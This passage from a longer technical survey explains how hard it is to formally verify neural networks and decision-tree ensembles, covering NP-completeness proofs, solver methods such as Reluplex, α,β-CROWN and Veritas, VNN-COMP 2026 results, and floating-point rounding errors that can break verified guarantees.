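Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits makes a neural network produce an output within given limits. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The rest of the translation is short:

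- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- The output adds up the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true.

A program that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach that number would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This proof has a gap because inputs can be fractions. For example, the contradictory clauses "a or a or a" and "not a or not a or not a" both evaluate to 1 at a = 0.5, so the network's output wrongly indicates that both can be satisfied. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to keep every input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these neurons allow every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, a − 0.5)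 − 0.5, which is zero only if a is 0 or 1. This repairs the proof, and the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to the ReLU neurons. Once the state of each one, active or inactive, is known, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. So if the number of ReLU neurons is fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the paper, shows that the problem remains in NP for any piecewise linear activation function.

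None of this determines how long a particular check will take. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with 2 to 100 variables, and the largest can have up to 700 ReLU neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools decided all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds per network. Random puzzles of this size aren't especially hard, but a tool that had to check every case would never have finished the larger ones.

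### Counting undecided neurons

The quickest way to find the undecided neurons is to compute an interval for each sum from the smallest and largest values of its inputs. The two-neuron network from Section 2 has the sums p − x and x − 0.5:

| Knob p | Input x | p − x | x − 0.5 | Undecided neurons | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
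| 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row covers the domain searched for a candidate setting. The second covers the check of one candidate, p = 1.2 with a radius of 0.1, for all inputs. The third covers a small neighbourhood of a single point, where the network is the linear function y = 2p − 3x + 1.5 and the solver has no cases to consider. A network with a million neurons can therefore be much easier to check in a tiny region than one with a few hundred neurons in a wide region.

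### Lazy case splitting

A general SMT solver receives each ReLU as an "or" between two cases and has to choose one. Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm to postpone this choice. For each neuron it keeps the incoming sum b and the output h, which may temporarily violate h = max(0, b). It then picks a violated neuron, changes b or h to match the other, and repairs the equations that this change breaks. It splits a neuron into two cases only after correcting it five times.

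Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two ReLU neurons whose output always equals its input. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with all values at zero and raises the output to 0.5. This forces one neuron's h to 0.5 while its b is still 0, so Reluplex raises b to 0.5 as well. Repairing the equations then moves the input to 0.5, which solves the problem without any splits.

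The Reluplex solver was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The system uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB. The solvers were compared on eight simple problems that all had a solution, with a limit of four hours each. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Part of this advantage came from using floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions.

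Proofs took much longer. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs averaged 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network, which is still a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often decided all the others. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, kept the lazy splitting.

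### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The strongest verifiers now avoid most of the exact equations. They bound each neuron's output between straight lines and carry these bounds through the network. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, works this way.

As an example of one step, suppose the two neurons h₁ = max(0, p − x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5) feed a new output, q = h₁ + 2h₂, and we want to prove q ≤ 2.1 over the whole domain. Interval arithmetic gives h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 0.5, so q ≤ 3. This bound is too high because it combines the maximum of h₁, at x = 0, with the maximum of h₂, at x = 1, even though both neurons depend on the same x.

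If a neuron's sum b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies on or below the straight line from 0 at b = l to u at b = u:

h ≤ u(b − l) / (u − l)

For the first neuron, l = −1 and u = 2, so h₁ ≤ 2(p − x + 1)/3. For the second, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so h₂ ≤ x/2. Putting both into q gives

q ≤ 2(p − x + 1)/3 + x = (2p + x + 2)/3,

which is at most 7/3, or about 2.33. This is better than 3 but still above 2.1, so the verifier splits the first neuron:

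- **Active (p ≥ x):** h₁ = p − x, so q ≤ p − x + x = p ≤ 2.
- **Inactive (p ≤ x):** h₁ = 0, so q ≤ x ≤ 1.

Both bounds are below 2.1, which proves the assertion. The second neuron never had to be split, so two cases were enough instead of four. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

For an undecided neuron, any line αb with a slope α between 0 and 1 gives a lower bound h ≥ αb, and α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes to get the tightest result. It uses a second set of numbers, β, to include conditions such as p ≥ x in the bounds. These calculations are mostly matrix operations, so a graphics processor can work on many branches at once.

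Other tools combine the two traditions. NeuralSAT learns from contradictions as an SMT solver does, but uses linear bounds instead of the exact arithmetic component. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to look for newly decided neurons after each split. In the paper's small example, the first bounds put one neuron's sum between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program raised the lower bound to 0, so the search never had to split that neuron.

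CORA and PyRAT use *zonotopes*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Near p = 1.2 and x = 0.7, the two neurons become h₁ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂ and h₂ = 0.2 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the coefficients. The e₂ terms cancel in h₁ + h₂, which leaves the exact range of 0.6 to 0.8. Adding the neurons' separate intervals would give 0.4 to 1.

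### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 took place in July in Lisbon. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, up from 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the problems, with one wrong answer. Vibecheck came second, deciding 92% with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

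The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of the benchmarks. The time limits are averages per problem.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Limit | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | Stability in ring-shaped regions | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety in the whole state space | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
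| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice in given regions | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Output limit over the whole domain | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Error limits, monotonicity | 111 s | 194 of 194 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to pixels of one photo | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
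| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The largest network in the table was easier to check than the transformers with under 80,000 parameters, so size doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The shares also depend on how people chose the problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of these benchmarks and removed the easiest problems from the last two. Tool developers may also tune their settings for each benchmark, so a new user might get worse results.

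SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows roughly what to expect without such effort. It searches for a counterexample with gradients, tries bound propagation once and never splits the problem. It decided 46% of the problems but also gave 14 wrong answers.

### Wide domains and repeated checks

Most of the image problems cover a small neighbourhood of one input. Katz and colleagues measured what happens as such a neighbourhood grows. On one ACAS Xu network, they checked whether the advice stays the same when every input changes by up to δ. At the hardest of their five points, the proofs took:

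| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

Checking a neighbourhood ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long. Today's tools are far faster, but the number of undecided neurons still grows in the same way as the neighbourhood widens.

The benchmarks closest to knob search have wide domains and few inputs. When there are few inputs, a tool can split the domain instead of the neurons, and each smaller box leaves fewer neurons undecided. SMLP's reported problems at Intel have about 5 to 20 inputs and knobs. Halving the range of every variable gives 32 boxes for 5 variables and more than a million for 20.

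Even these benchmarks may make the tools look more capable than they are. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of their weights are zero. SobolBox, which only samples the network and can't prove anything, gave the right verdict on all 32 lattice problems, so few of their thresholds can lie very close to the network's true extremes. A binary search for the best setting, by contrast, moves its thresholds ever closer to the optimum. On the quadrotor benchmark, whose networks are tiny, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 problems, and the next best tool decided nine.

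Searching for knob settings also requires repeating the check many times. One of the two-day runs on Intel's models made about 2,750 searches for candidates and counterexamples. If each took 100 seconds, a common time limit in the competition, they would take more than three days in total.

Brauße and colleagues write that specialised verifiers scale to much larger problems than SMT solvers, and that they are working on support for these verifiers in SMLP. Such a verifier would suit the counterexample search, which looks for one violation within a box of knobs and inputs. The candidate search is a harder fit because it has to avoid all the excluded boxes. Competition tools take their input as a list of alternatives, each a plain conjunction. With five knobs, a point can lie outside a box in ten ways, so a direct translation of ten excluded boxes has 10¹⁰ alternatives, although most would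 be empty or redundant.

### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

Bound propagation also works for smooth functions, but splitting helps less. Splitting a ReLU neuron gives two exactly straight pieces, while the pieces of a split sigmoid are still curved. Between 0 and 2, the sigmoid rises up to 0.041 above the straight line through its end points, and splitting the range at 1 reduces this gap to at most 0.012. Further splits shrink the gap but never remove it, so an assertion that holds only narrowly may need a great many splits.

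Transformers, the networks behind language models, add two further difficulties, both in their *attention* layers. These layers compute a score for each pair of positions in the input and convert the scores into weights with *softmax*, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so every weight depends on every score. They also multiply input-dependent values together, both to compute the scores and to apply the weights. A verifier has to bound all these products, and the errors in its bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

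The vision transformers in VNN-COMP show how quickly checking becomes hard. They have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. The properties let each pixel change by only 1/255 of its range, yet α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of the 200. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but Ladner and colleagues don't explain this result. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" might score just as well. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

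### Language models

For a language model, even choosing the domain is hard. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers properties that must hold for every text up to a given length. In the worst case, a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box has to try all of these texts. The 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight tokens. The paper concludes that verification needs domains with more structure, such as texts that follow a formal grammar.

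The alternative is to vary the numbers that represent one text inside the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did this for BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). For GPT-2, it checked whether the predicted next token could change. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples.

These certificates are weaker than proofs, because the method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but random tests and gradient searches showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the tests found no wrong certificates, though they could have missed some. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies CORA to language models, notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so they can fail to prove true statements.

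Verifiers can give complete answers for small networks that take a language model's output as input. One VNN-COMP benchmark converts each sentence into 30 numbers and passes them to a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which must recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each property covers a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs cover only the classifier, so they give no guarantee for a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

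By late 2026, researchers had verified local properties of small transformers and obtained partly statistical certificates for GPT-2. None of this work comes close to exploring a modern language model over all its inputs.

### Networks that are easier to check

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are undecided while its outputs stay the same. Li and Nguyen use it to create harder test problems.

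Training can also make a network easier to check. Duong and colleagues mention earlier methods that reward a network during training for having decided neurons, or that replace those neurons with linear functions afterwards. *Certified training* instead bounds the network's outputs over a neighbourhood of each training example and penalises the network if the worst case within those bounds is wrong.

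The VNN-COMP benchmark on certified training shows the price. For small changes to CIFAR-10 images, of up to 2/255 per pixel, its designer Konstantin Kaulen trained two networks and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Correct on normal images | Proved correct for all small changes | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

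The wider network is more accurate, but the verifier could prove less about it and ran out of time more than twice as often. If the goal is a guarantee, the smaller network is the better choice.

Networks can also be designed to be easier to check. The structure of two-level lattice networks allows faster, specialised algorithms. For transformers, some researchers limit how quickly the output can change anywhere in the domain. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that these limits become very loose over many layers and prevent the sharp attention that a model needs to follow exact procedures.

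Certified training targets small neighbourhoods, so it may do little for a search over whole knob ranges. Such training also cannot usefully decide every ReLU neuron over the entire domain, because the network would then be a single linear function and the engineer could have fitted a linear model instead. A network that is useful for exploration needs some undecided neurons, and the practical aim is to keep only as many as fitting the data requires.

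## How large a tree ensemble can be checked?

A solver that checks a tree ensemble must determine which leaf the input reaches in every tree. Even 10 trees with 64 leaves each have 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of leaves (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020, *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*). Many of these combinations are impossible because the trees' conditions contradict each other, and verification methods differ mainly in how they use these contradictions.

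### Leaves as boxes

Each comparison on the way to a leaf limits one variable, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. Here are three small trees with a knob p and an input x, both from 0 to 10:

h₁ = If(p < 4, 5, 1)

h₂ = If(p < 6, If(x < 5, 0, 2), 3)

h₃ = If(x < 3, 4, 1)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃. It always comes from one leaf per tree, and the boxes of these leaves must overlap. For example, h₁ = 5 needs p < 4 and h₂ = 3 needs p ≥ 6, so these two values never occur together. Of the 12 combinations of leaves, eight are possible, and they give these outputs:

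| | x < 3 | 3 ≤ x < 5 | x ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 ≤ p < 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p ≥ 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

To find out whether y can reach 10, a solver looks for three overlapping leaves whose values add up to at least 10. The largest leaf values in the three trees add up to 12, but those leaves don't overlap. The maximum is 9, so y can't reach 10.

### Why one tree is easy and many are hard

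A single tree can be checked one leaf at a time, because there are no other trees to combine it with. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use this to check *robustness*, which means that no small change to a given input alters the prediction. Their program visits every leaf with a different prediction and computes how far the input would have to move to enter that leaf's box. For example, h₂ is 0 at p = 5 and x = 1. Reaching the leaf with the value 2 requires raising x by 4, and reaching the leaf with the value 3 requires raising p by 1, so the smallest change that alters the output is 1. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

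Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles. The 3-SAT proof from the previous section also works here, with a small tree replacing the neuron for each clause. The tree tests the clause's three variables and outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Fractional values, which invalidated the first proof for neural networks, don't affect this one because a comparison like a < 0.5 is either true or false.

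Ensembles of shallow trees can also be hard to check. An ensemble is *sensitive* if changing only certain variables, such as a person's age, can change its prediction. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved that checking for sensitivity is NP-hard even if every tree makes a single comparison. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12, three trees each output their number or 0, depending on their own yes-or-no variable. A fourth tree outputs −12.5 or −11.5, depending on an extra variable. Changing the extra variable flips the sign of the total only if the other trees' outputs add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do.

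However, finding the largest output of such one-comparison trees is easy, because each variable can take its best value independently of the others. So the difficulty depends on the question as well as the model.

### Encodings for general solvers

Kantchelian and colleagues translated ensembles into mixed-integer programs. Their encoding has a 0-or-1 switch for every threshold and a number for every leaf. In the example, switch a is 1 when p < 4 and switch b is 1 when p < 6, so a ≤ b. Each tree's leaf numbers add up to 1, and a leaf's number can be 1 only if the switches match its path. Choosing h₁ = 5 sets a to 1, which forces b to 1 and rules out h₂ = 3.

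As with neural networks, letting the switches be fractions gives an upper bound on the output. For the three trees this bound happens to be exactly 9, but for real ensembles it is looser. On nine data sets, Chen and colleagues used such relaxed programs to compute how far an input can move with a guarantee that the prediction stays the same. The guaranteed distances were only between an eighth and a third of the true ones.

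In 2019, Einziger et al. and Sato et al. gave tree ensembles to SMT solvers instead. Devos et al. added two steps. Before calling the solver, their program deletes every leaf that the question makes unreachable. For a question about p ≥ 6, for example, h₁ and h₂ each have one leaf left, so the solver only has to choose a leaf in h₃. If the solver runs out of time, the program splits the domain at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable and tries each part separately. An interrupted run still gives valid answers for the finished parts.

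### Regions, cliques and bounds

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE, a tool that lists all the regions in which the output is constant. VoTE goes through the trees one by one, tracks the box shared by the chosen leaves, and drops a combination as soon as this box is empty. For the three trees, it would list eight regions and check the property in each.

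Chen and colleagues draw the leaves as a graph, with a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point. This is not true of all shapes, since three discs can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. A possible combination of leaves is therefore a *clique* (a set in which each leaf is linked to every other) with one leaf from each tree.

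Their method computes an upper bound and tightens it by merging trees, instead of listing all cliques. Adding each tree's largest leaf value gives an initial bound of 12. Merging h₁ and h₂ produces five pairs of overlapping leaves, whose largest sum is 7, so the bound falls to 7 + 4 = 11. Merging in h₃ gives the exact maximum, 9. An engineer who only needs to prove y < 12 can stop after the first merge.

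In their 2019 tests, this method was 3 to about 3,000 times as fast as the mixed-integer program. The largest speed-up was on a particle-physics data set, where it took 1.3 seconds per input instead of 68 minutes. However, the faster method gives only a lower bound on the distance, while the mixed-integer program gives the exact distance. The bounds were 66% to 100% of the true distances, and 79% on the particle-physics data.

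Veritas, a tool that Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, searches the same combinations one leaf at a time. It rates each partial combination by adding the values chosen so far to the largest value that each remaining tree can still contribute. It always continues with the highest rating:

1. With h₁ = 5, h₂ can add at most 2 and h₃ at most 4, so the rating is 11. With h₁ = 1, it is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8.
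2. Veritas continues with h₁ = 5. Choosing h₂ = 2 requires x ≥ 5, which limits h₃ to 1 and gives a rating of 8. Choosing h₂ = 0 gives 5 + 0 + 4 = 9.
3. It continues with h₂ = 0 and adds h₃ = 4, which completes a combination worth 9. No other rating is above 8, so 9 is the maximum.

The search never had to explore the settings with p ≥ 4 any further. If it stops early, the highest remaining rating is still a valid upper bound. A variant that gives less weight to the remaining trees finds complete combinations sooner, which give lower bounds.

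Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on random problems with 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, with a 30-second limit. The gap between its lower and upper bounds was at most half of the upper bound in over 95% of cases on three of the four data sets, and in 69% of cases on the fourth. Bounds that far apart can be used to check whether a prediction stays far below a limit, but they are too loose for choosing between two good designs.

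### Sensitivity checks in 2025 and 2026

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) presents a sensitivity checker that uses constraints on weighted sums of yes-or-no variables. It was faster than the plain mixed-integer encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues. Varshney and colleagues then improved the mixed-integer encoding, and their version was faster than both.

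Like the monotonicity check on the earthquake models, a sensitivity check needs two copies of the ensemble. Many leaves don't depend on the variables that may change, and the main improvement adds constraints that use this. If only x may change in the example, both copies must reach the same leaf of h₁, so its value cancels out of the difference and the optimiser has to compare only h₂ and h₃. The constraints don't exclude any solutions, but without them the optimiser would have to derive the cancellation again on every branch.

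Their tool, SViM, ran on one processor core with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Problems | Total | SViM timeouts | Plain mixed-integer timeouts | Ahmad and colleagues, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 4 to 800 trees | 1,290 | 0 | 153 | 205 |
| Several classes, mostly 100 trees | 538 | 0 | 256 | not applicable |

On the two-class problems that took at least a second, SViM was on average about 8 times as fast as the plain encoding and 5 times as fast as the checker by Ahmad and colleagues. On the others it was about 15 times as fast as the plain encoding.

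Varshney and colleagues write in their abstract that SViM scales to 800 trees of depth 8, but they list no model with both. Their 800-tree models, trained on credit data with 20 variables, have an average depth of 4 or 5, and depth 8 occurs only with 60 trees. Checking 800 fairly shallow trees exactly is still a large advance on the 25 trees in VoTE's collision study.

A sensitive pair shows that a problem exists, but not how widespread it is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the regions from which a change in the chosen variables can alter the output by more than a set amount. Its tool, XCount, splits the count into overlapping parts and combines them into an estimate with guaranteed bounds on its error and confidence. In tests on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, XCount was about ten times as fast as general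 counting programs. The count is not a failure rate, because the regions vary greatly in size and some contain no realistic inputs.

### What makes an ensemble hard

The number of trees is only one factor. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE on models that predict from six variables whether two vehicles will collide. These are their 2019 times for checking robustness around 3,000 test cases:

| Trees | Depth | Random forest | Boosted trees |
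|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 56 s | 26 s |
| 25 | 10 | 286 s | 69 s |
| 20 | 15 | 273 s | 222 s |
| 25 | 15 | 1,651 s | 511 s |

Adding five trees to the forests made them take five to six times as long to check, about the same increase as adding five levels of depth. The boosted trees were easier to check, probably because they were trained with CatBoost, which by default uses the same comparison at every node on a level. A CatBoost tree of depth 10 therefore contains only 10 different comparisons, whereas an ordinary tree of that depth can contain 1,023.

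Forests with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth can take very different times to check. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training data, the time to check a forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20 rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. Many branches in the original forests had stopped short of the maximum depth, and the noise made them grow longer.

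The number of variables limits how many regions can exist. A hundred trees of depth 6 contain up to 6,300 comparisons. If these are spread evenly over 5 variables, they divide each variable's range into 1,261 intervals, giving at most 3 × 10¹⁵ cells. With 20 variables the limit is about 10⁵⁰, and with 100 variables it is 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, which equals the number of combinations of leaves. For a fixed number of variables, the limit grows only polynomially with the number of trees, and Chen and colleagues proved the same for the time an exact check takes. SMLP's problems at Intel are at the lower end of these sizes, but even 10¹⁵ cells are too many to list.

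VoTE's results show the same effect. With six variables, the number of regions grew more slowly with each added tree, because new trees increasingly contradicted the old ones. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 variables, it showed no sign of slowing. VoTE listed all regions for four trees of depth 10, but with five trees it had not finished after 72 hours.

An ensemble with many regions can still be easy to check. If no two trees share a variable, every combination of leaves is possible. A large ensemble then has too many combinations to list, but its maximum output is the sum of each tree's largest leaf value. Ensembles are hard for methods based on bounds when the trees share enough variables to make this sum larger than the true maximum, but not enough to rule out most combinations.

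The width of the domain can matter more than anything else. On the same digit images, VoTE checked 100 boosted trees of depth 10 for all 10,500 test images in about eight minutes, because each check allowed only tiny changes within a window of 5 × 5 pixels. Devos and colleagues consider finding the maximum output over the whole domain the hardest task, measured by the number of possible solutions. An engineer looking for the best setting faces this task.

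A wide domain also lets in absurd cases. For a model trained on census data, Varshney and colleagues first got a sensitive pair of people, aged 66 and 86, who were listed as never having worked and as working 92 hours a week. They then made the search favour common values and avoid empty areas of the data, which reduced the average distance between the sensitive cases and the data from 0.57 to 0.17. Ruling out impossible combinations in the assumptions makes the answers more useful and often makes the search faster.

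### Flat outputs and sudden jumps

A tree ensemble's output is constant within each region, so every point in a whole box gives the same best result. In the example, every case with p < 4 and x < 3 gives y = 9. Gradient search is useless because the slope is zero almost everywhere. As with other models, the solver may return a point right next to an edge.

Suppose the engineer must choose one p for all values of x. The lowest output in the table is 6 for p < 4, 2 for 4 ≤ p < 6 and 5 for p ≥ 6, so any p below 4 guarantees an output of at least 6 if the part is made without deviation. With a stability radius of 0.5, only settings below 3.5 keep that guarantee. If the engineer chooses p = 3.9, the finished part may have p = 4.2, where the output falls to 2 at x = 4. A slightly tighter tolerance would not help much, because even a deviation of 0.1 causes the full drop. The engineer can look for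 a safer setting by repeating the search with a larger radius until the guarantee falls.

The guarantee in the example drops at p = 4 and partly recovers at p = 6. *Glitches* are dips or spikes like this within a very small neighbourhood, and they often indicate an inconsistency in the model. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) proves that finding them is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4.

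A classifier that predicts more than one class has to change its answer somewhere, so inputs right beside the boundary always fail a robustness check, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note. No such classifier can meet a requirement that the class never change under small deviations anywhere in the domain. The engineer has to limit the requirement to chosen settings or to a part of the domain away from the boundary.

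Flat regions could also speed up the search for stable settings. After a failure at p = 4.2, GearSATδ excludes the settings within r + δ of that point. But in a tree ensemble, the same failure occurs throughout the flat region containing that point, here for all p from 4 to 6. With a radius of 0.5, one step could exclude everything from 3.5 to 6.5. Since there are finitely many regions, a search that excludes them whole would end even without the margin δ.

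Specialised tree verifiers would suit the counterexample search, as would the verifiers for neural networks. The method by Chen and colleagues works for any box, and Veritas can compute the exact worst case inside a box if it has enough time.

### Comparison with neural networks

Checking either kind of model is NP-complete and needs only linear arithmetic, but trees are simpler in structure, with finitely many outputs and no layers through which errors in the bounds can build up. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes exact robustness checks, which take a lot of computation, as generally possible for decision trees but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

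Even so, trees aren't always the better choice for an engineer. The networks in that comparison are usually image classifiers, which are far larger than a model with ten knobs needs to be. Trees also need many leaves to approximate a smooth response. A tree needs 50 leaves to approximate a straight line from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.01, while a ReLU network can represent the line exactly with no undecided neurons. For the collision problem, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated ten times as much training data as an earlier study had used for a neural network, because the amount of data limits how large an ensemble can grow.

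They also pointed out in 2019 that no established benchmark compared different types of model on both accuracy and verification. Without one, the practical way to compare two types is to train both on the same data to the same accuracy, then time the same queries over the full domain.

Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it, and verified the tree with an SMT solver within seconds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that single trees are enough for harder problems, so they turned to ensembles, which are harder to check because leaves from different trees can combine in many ways.

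## Does a result about the model hold for the running code and the real system?

A solver proves statements about a formula. The program that runs the model rounds its numbers, so it computes a slightly different function, and the model itself only approximates the system. Which difference matters more depends on how the model is used. The ACAS Xu networks are meant to run on board a drone, so a rounding error could change the advice the drone follows. The engineer with the transmitter uses the model only to choose knob settings, so nearly all their risk comes from the difference between the model and the circuit.

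### Rounding in a small sum

Most models run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a minimal example of the effect on a sum with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is exactly 1. A 32-bit floating-point number can't store 2²⁴ + 1, or 16,777,217, so a program that adds first rounds to 16,777,216 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

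Ordinary decimals can cause the same problem. Suppose three trees contribute 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, and the model raises an alarm if the sum is at least 0. These decimals have no exact binary form, so the model file stores nearby values, which add up to about −0.0000000075. A solver that adds the stored values exactly proves that there is no alarm. The running code rounds the sum of the first two to the stored value of 0.3, so adding the third gives exactly 0 and the code raises the alarm.

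Because Kumar converted the boosted trees to 32-bit numbers, every comparison inside a tree has the same outcome in the solver and in XGBoost. But the solver adds the 100 leaf values exactly, while XGBoost rounds after each addition. If no partial sum exceeds 4 in size, each of the 100 additions is off by at most 0.00000012, so the total is off by at most 0.000012. Proving f ≤ −0.00002 instead of f ≤ 0 leaves enough margin to cover this error, so it also proves that the code never predicts sliding. Among the counterexamples Kumar lists for boosted trees, the smallest output is 0.045, thousands of times larger than the error, so rounding doesn't put those verdicts in doubt.

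In a neural network, the weights of each layer can magnify the rounding errors of the layers before it. Rounding can break a property of even a single neuron. The exact SoftSign function x/(|x| + 1) never falls as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029, because the program rounds the denominator up. This tiny drop violates a monotonicity rule that a solver could prove for the exact function.

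The order of the additions also varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the program processes at once, so the same model file can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

### Wrong verdicts from floating-point verifiers

Many specialised verifiers also round their own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the consequences on two trained image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier from Section 5, and ran the networks with five common implementations of the same layers. They then looked for images that MIPVerify had verified as robust but that the running network classified differently after a permitted small change. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, ranging from 8 of 64 for one graphics-card implementation to 32 of 64 for another, which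 uses a faster but less accurate algorithm.

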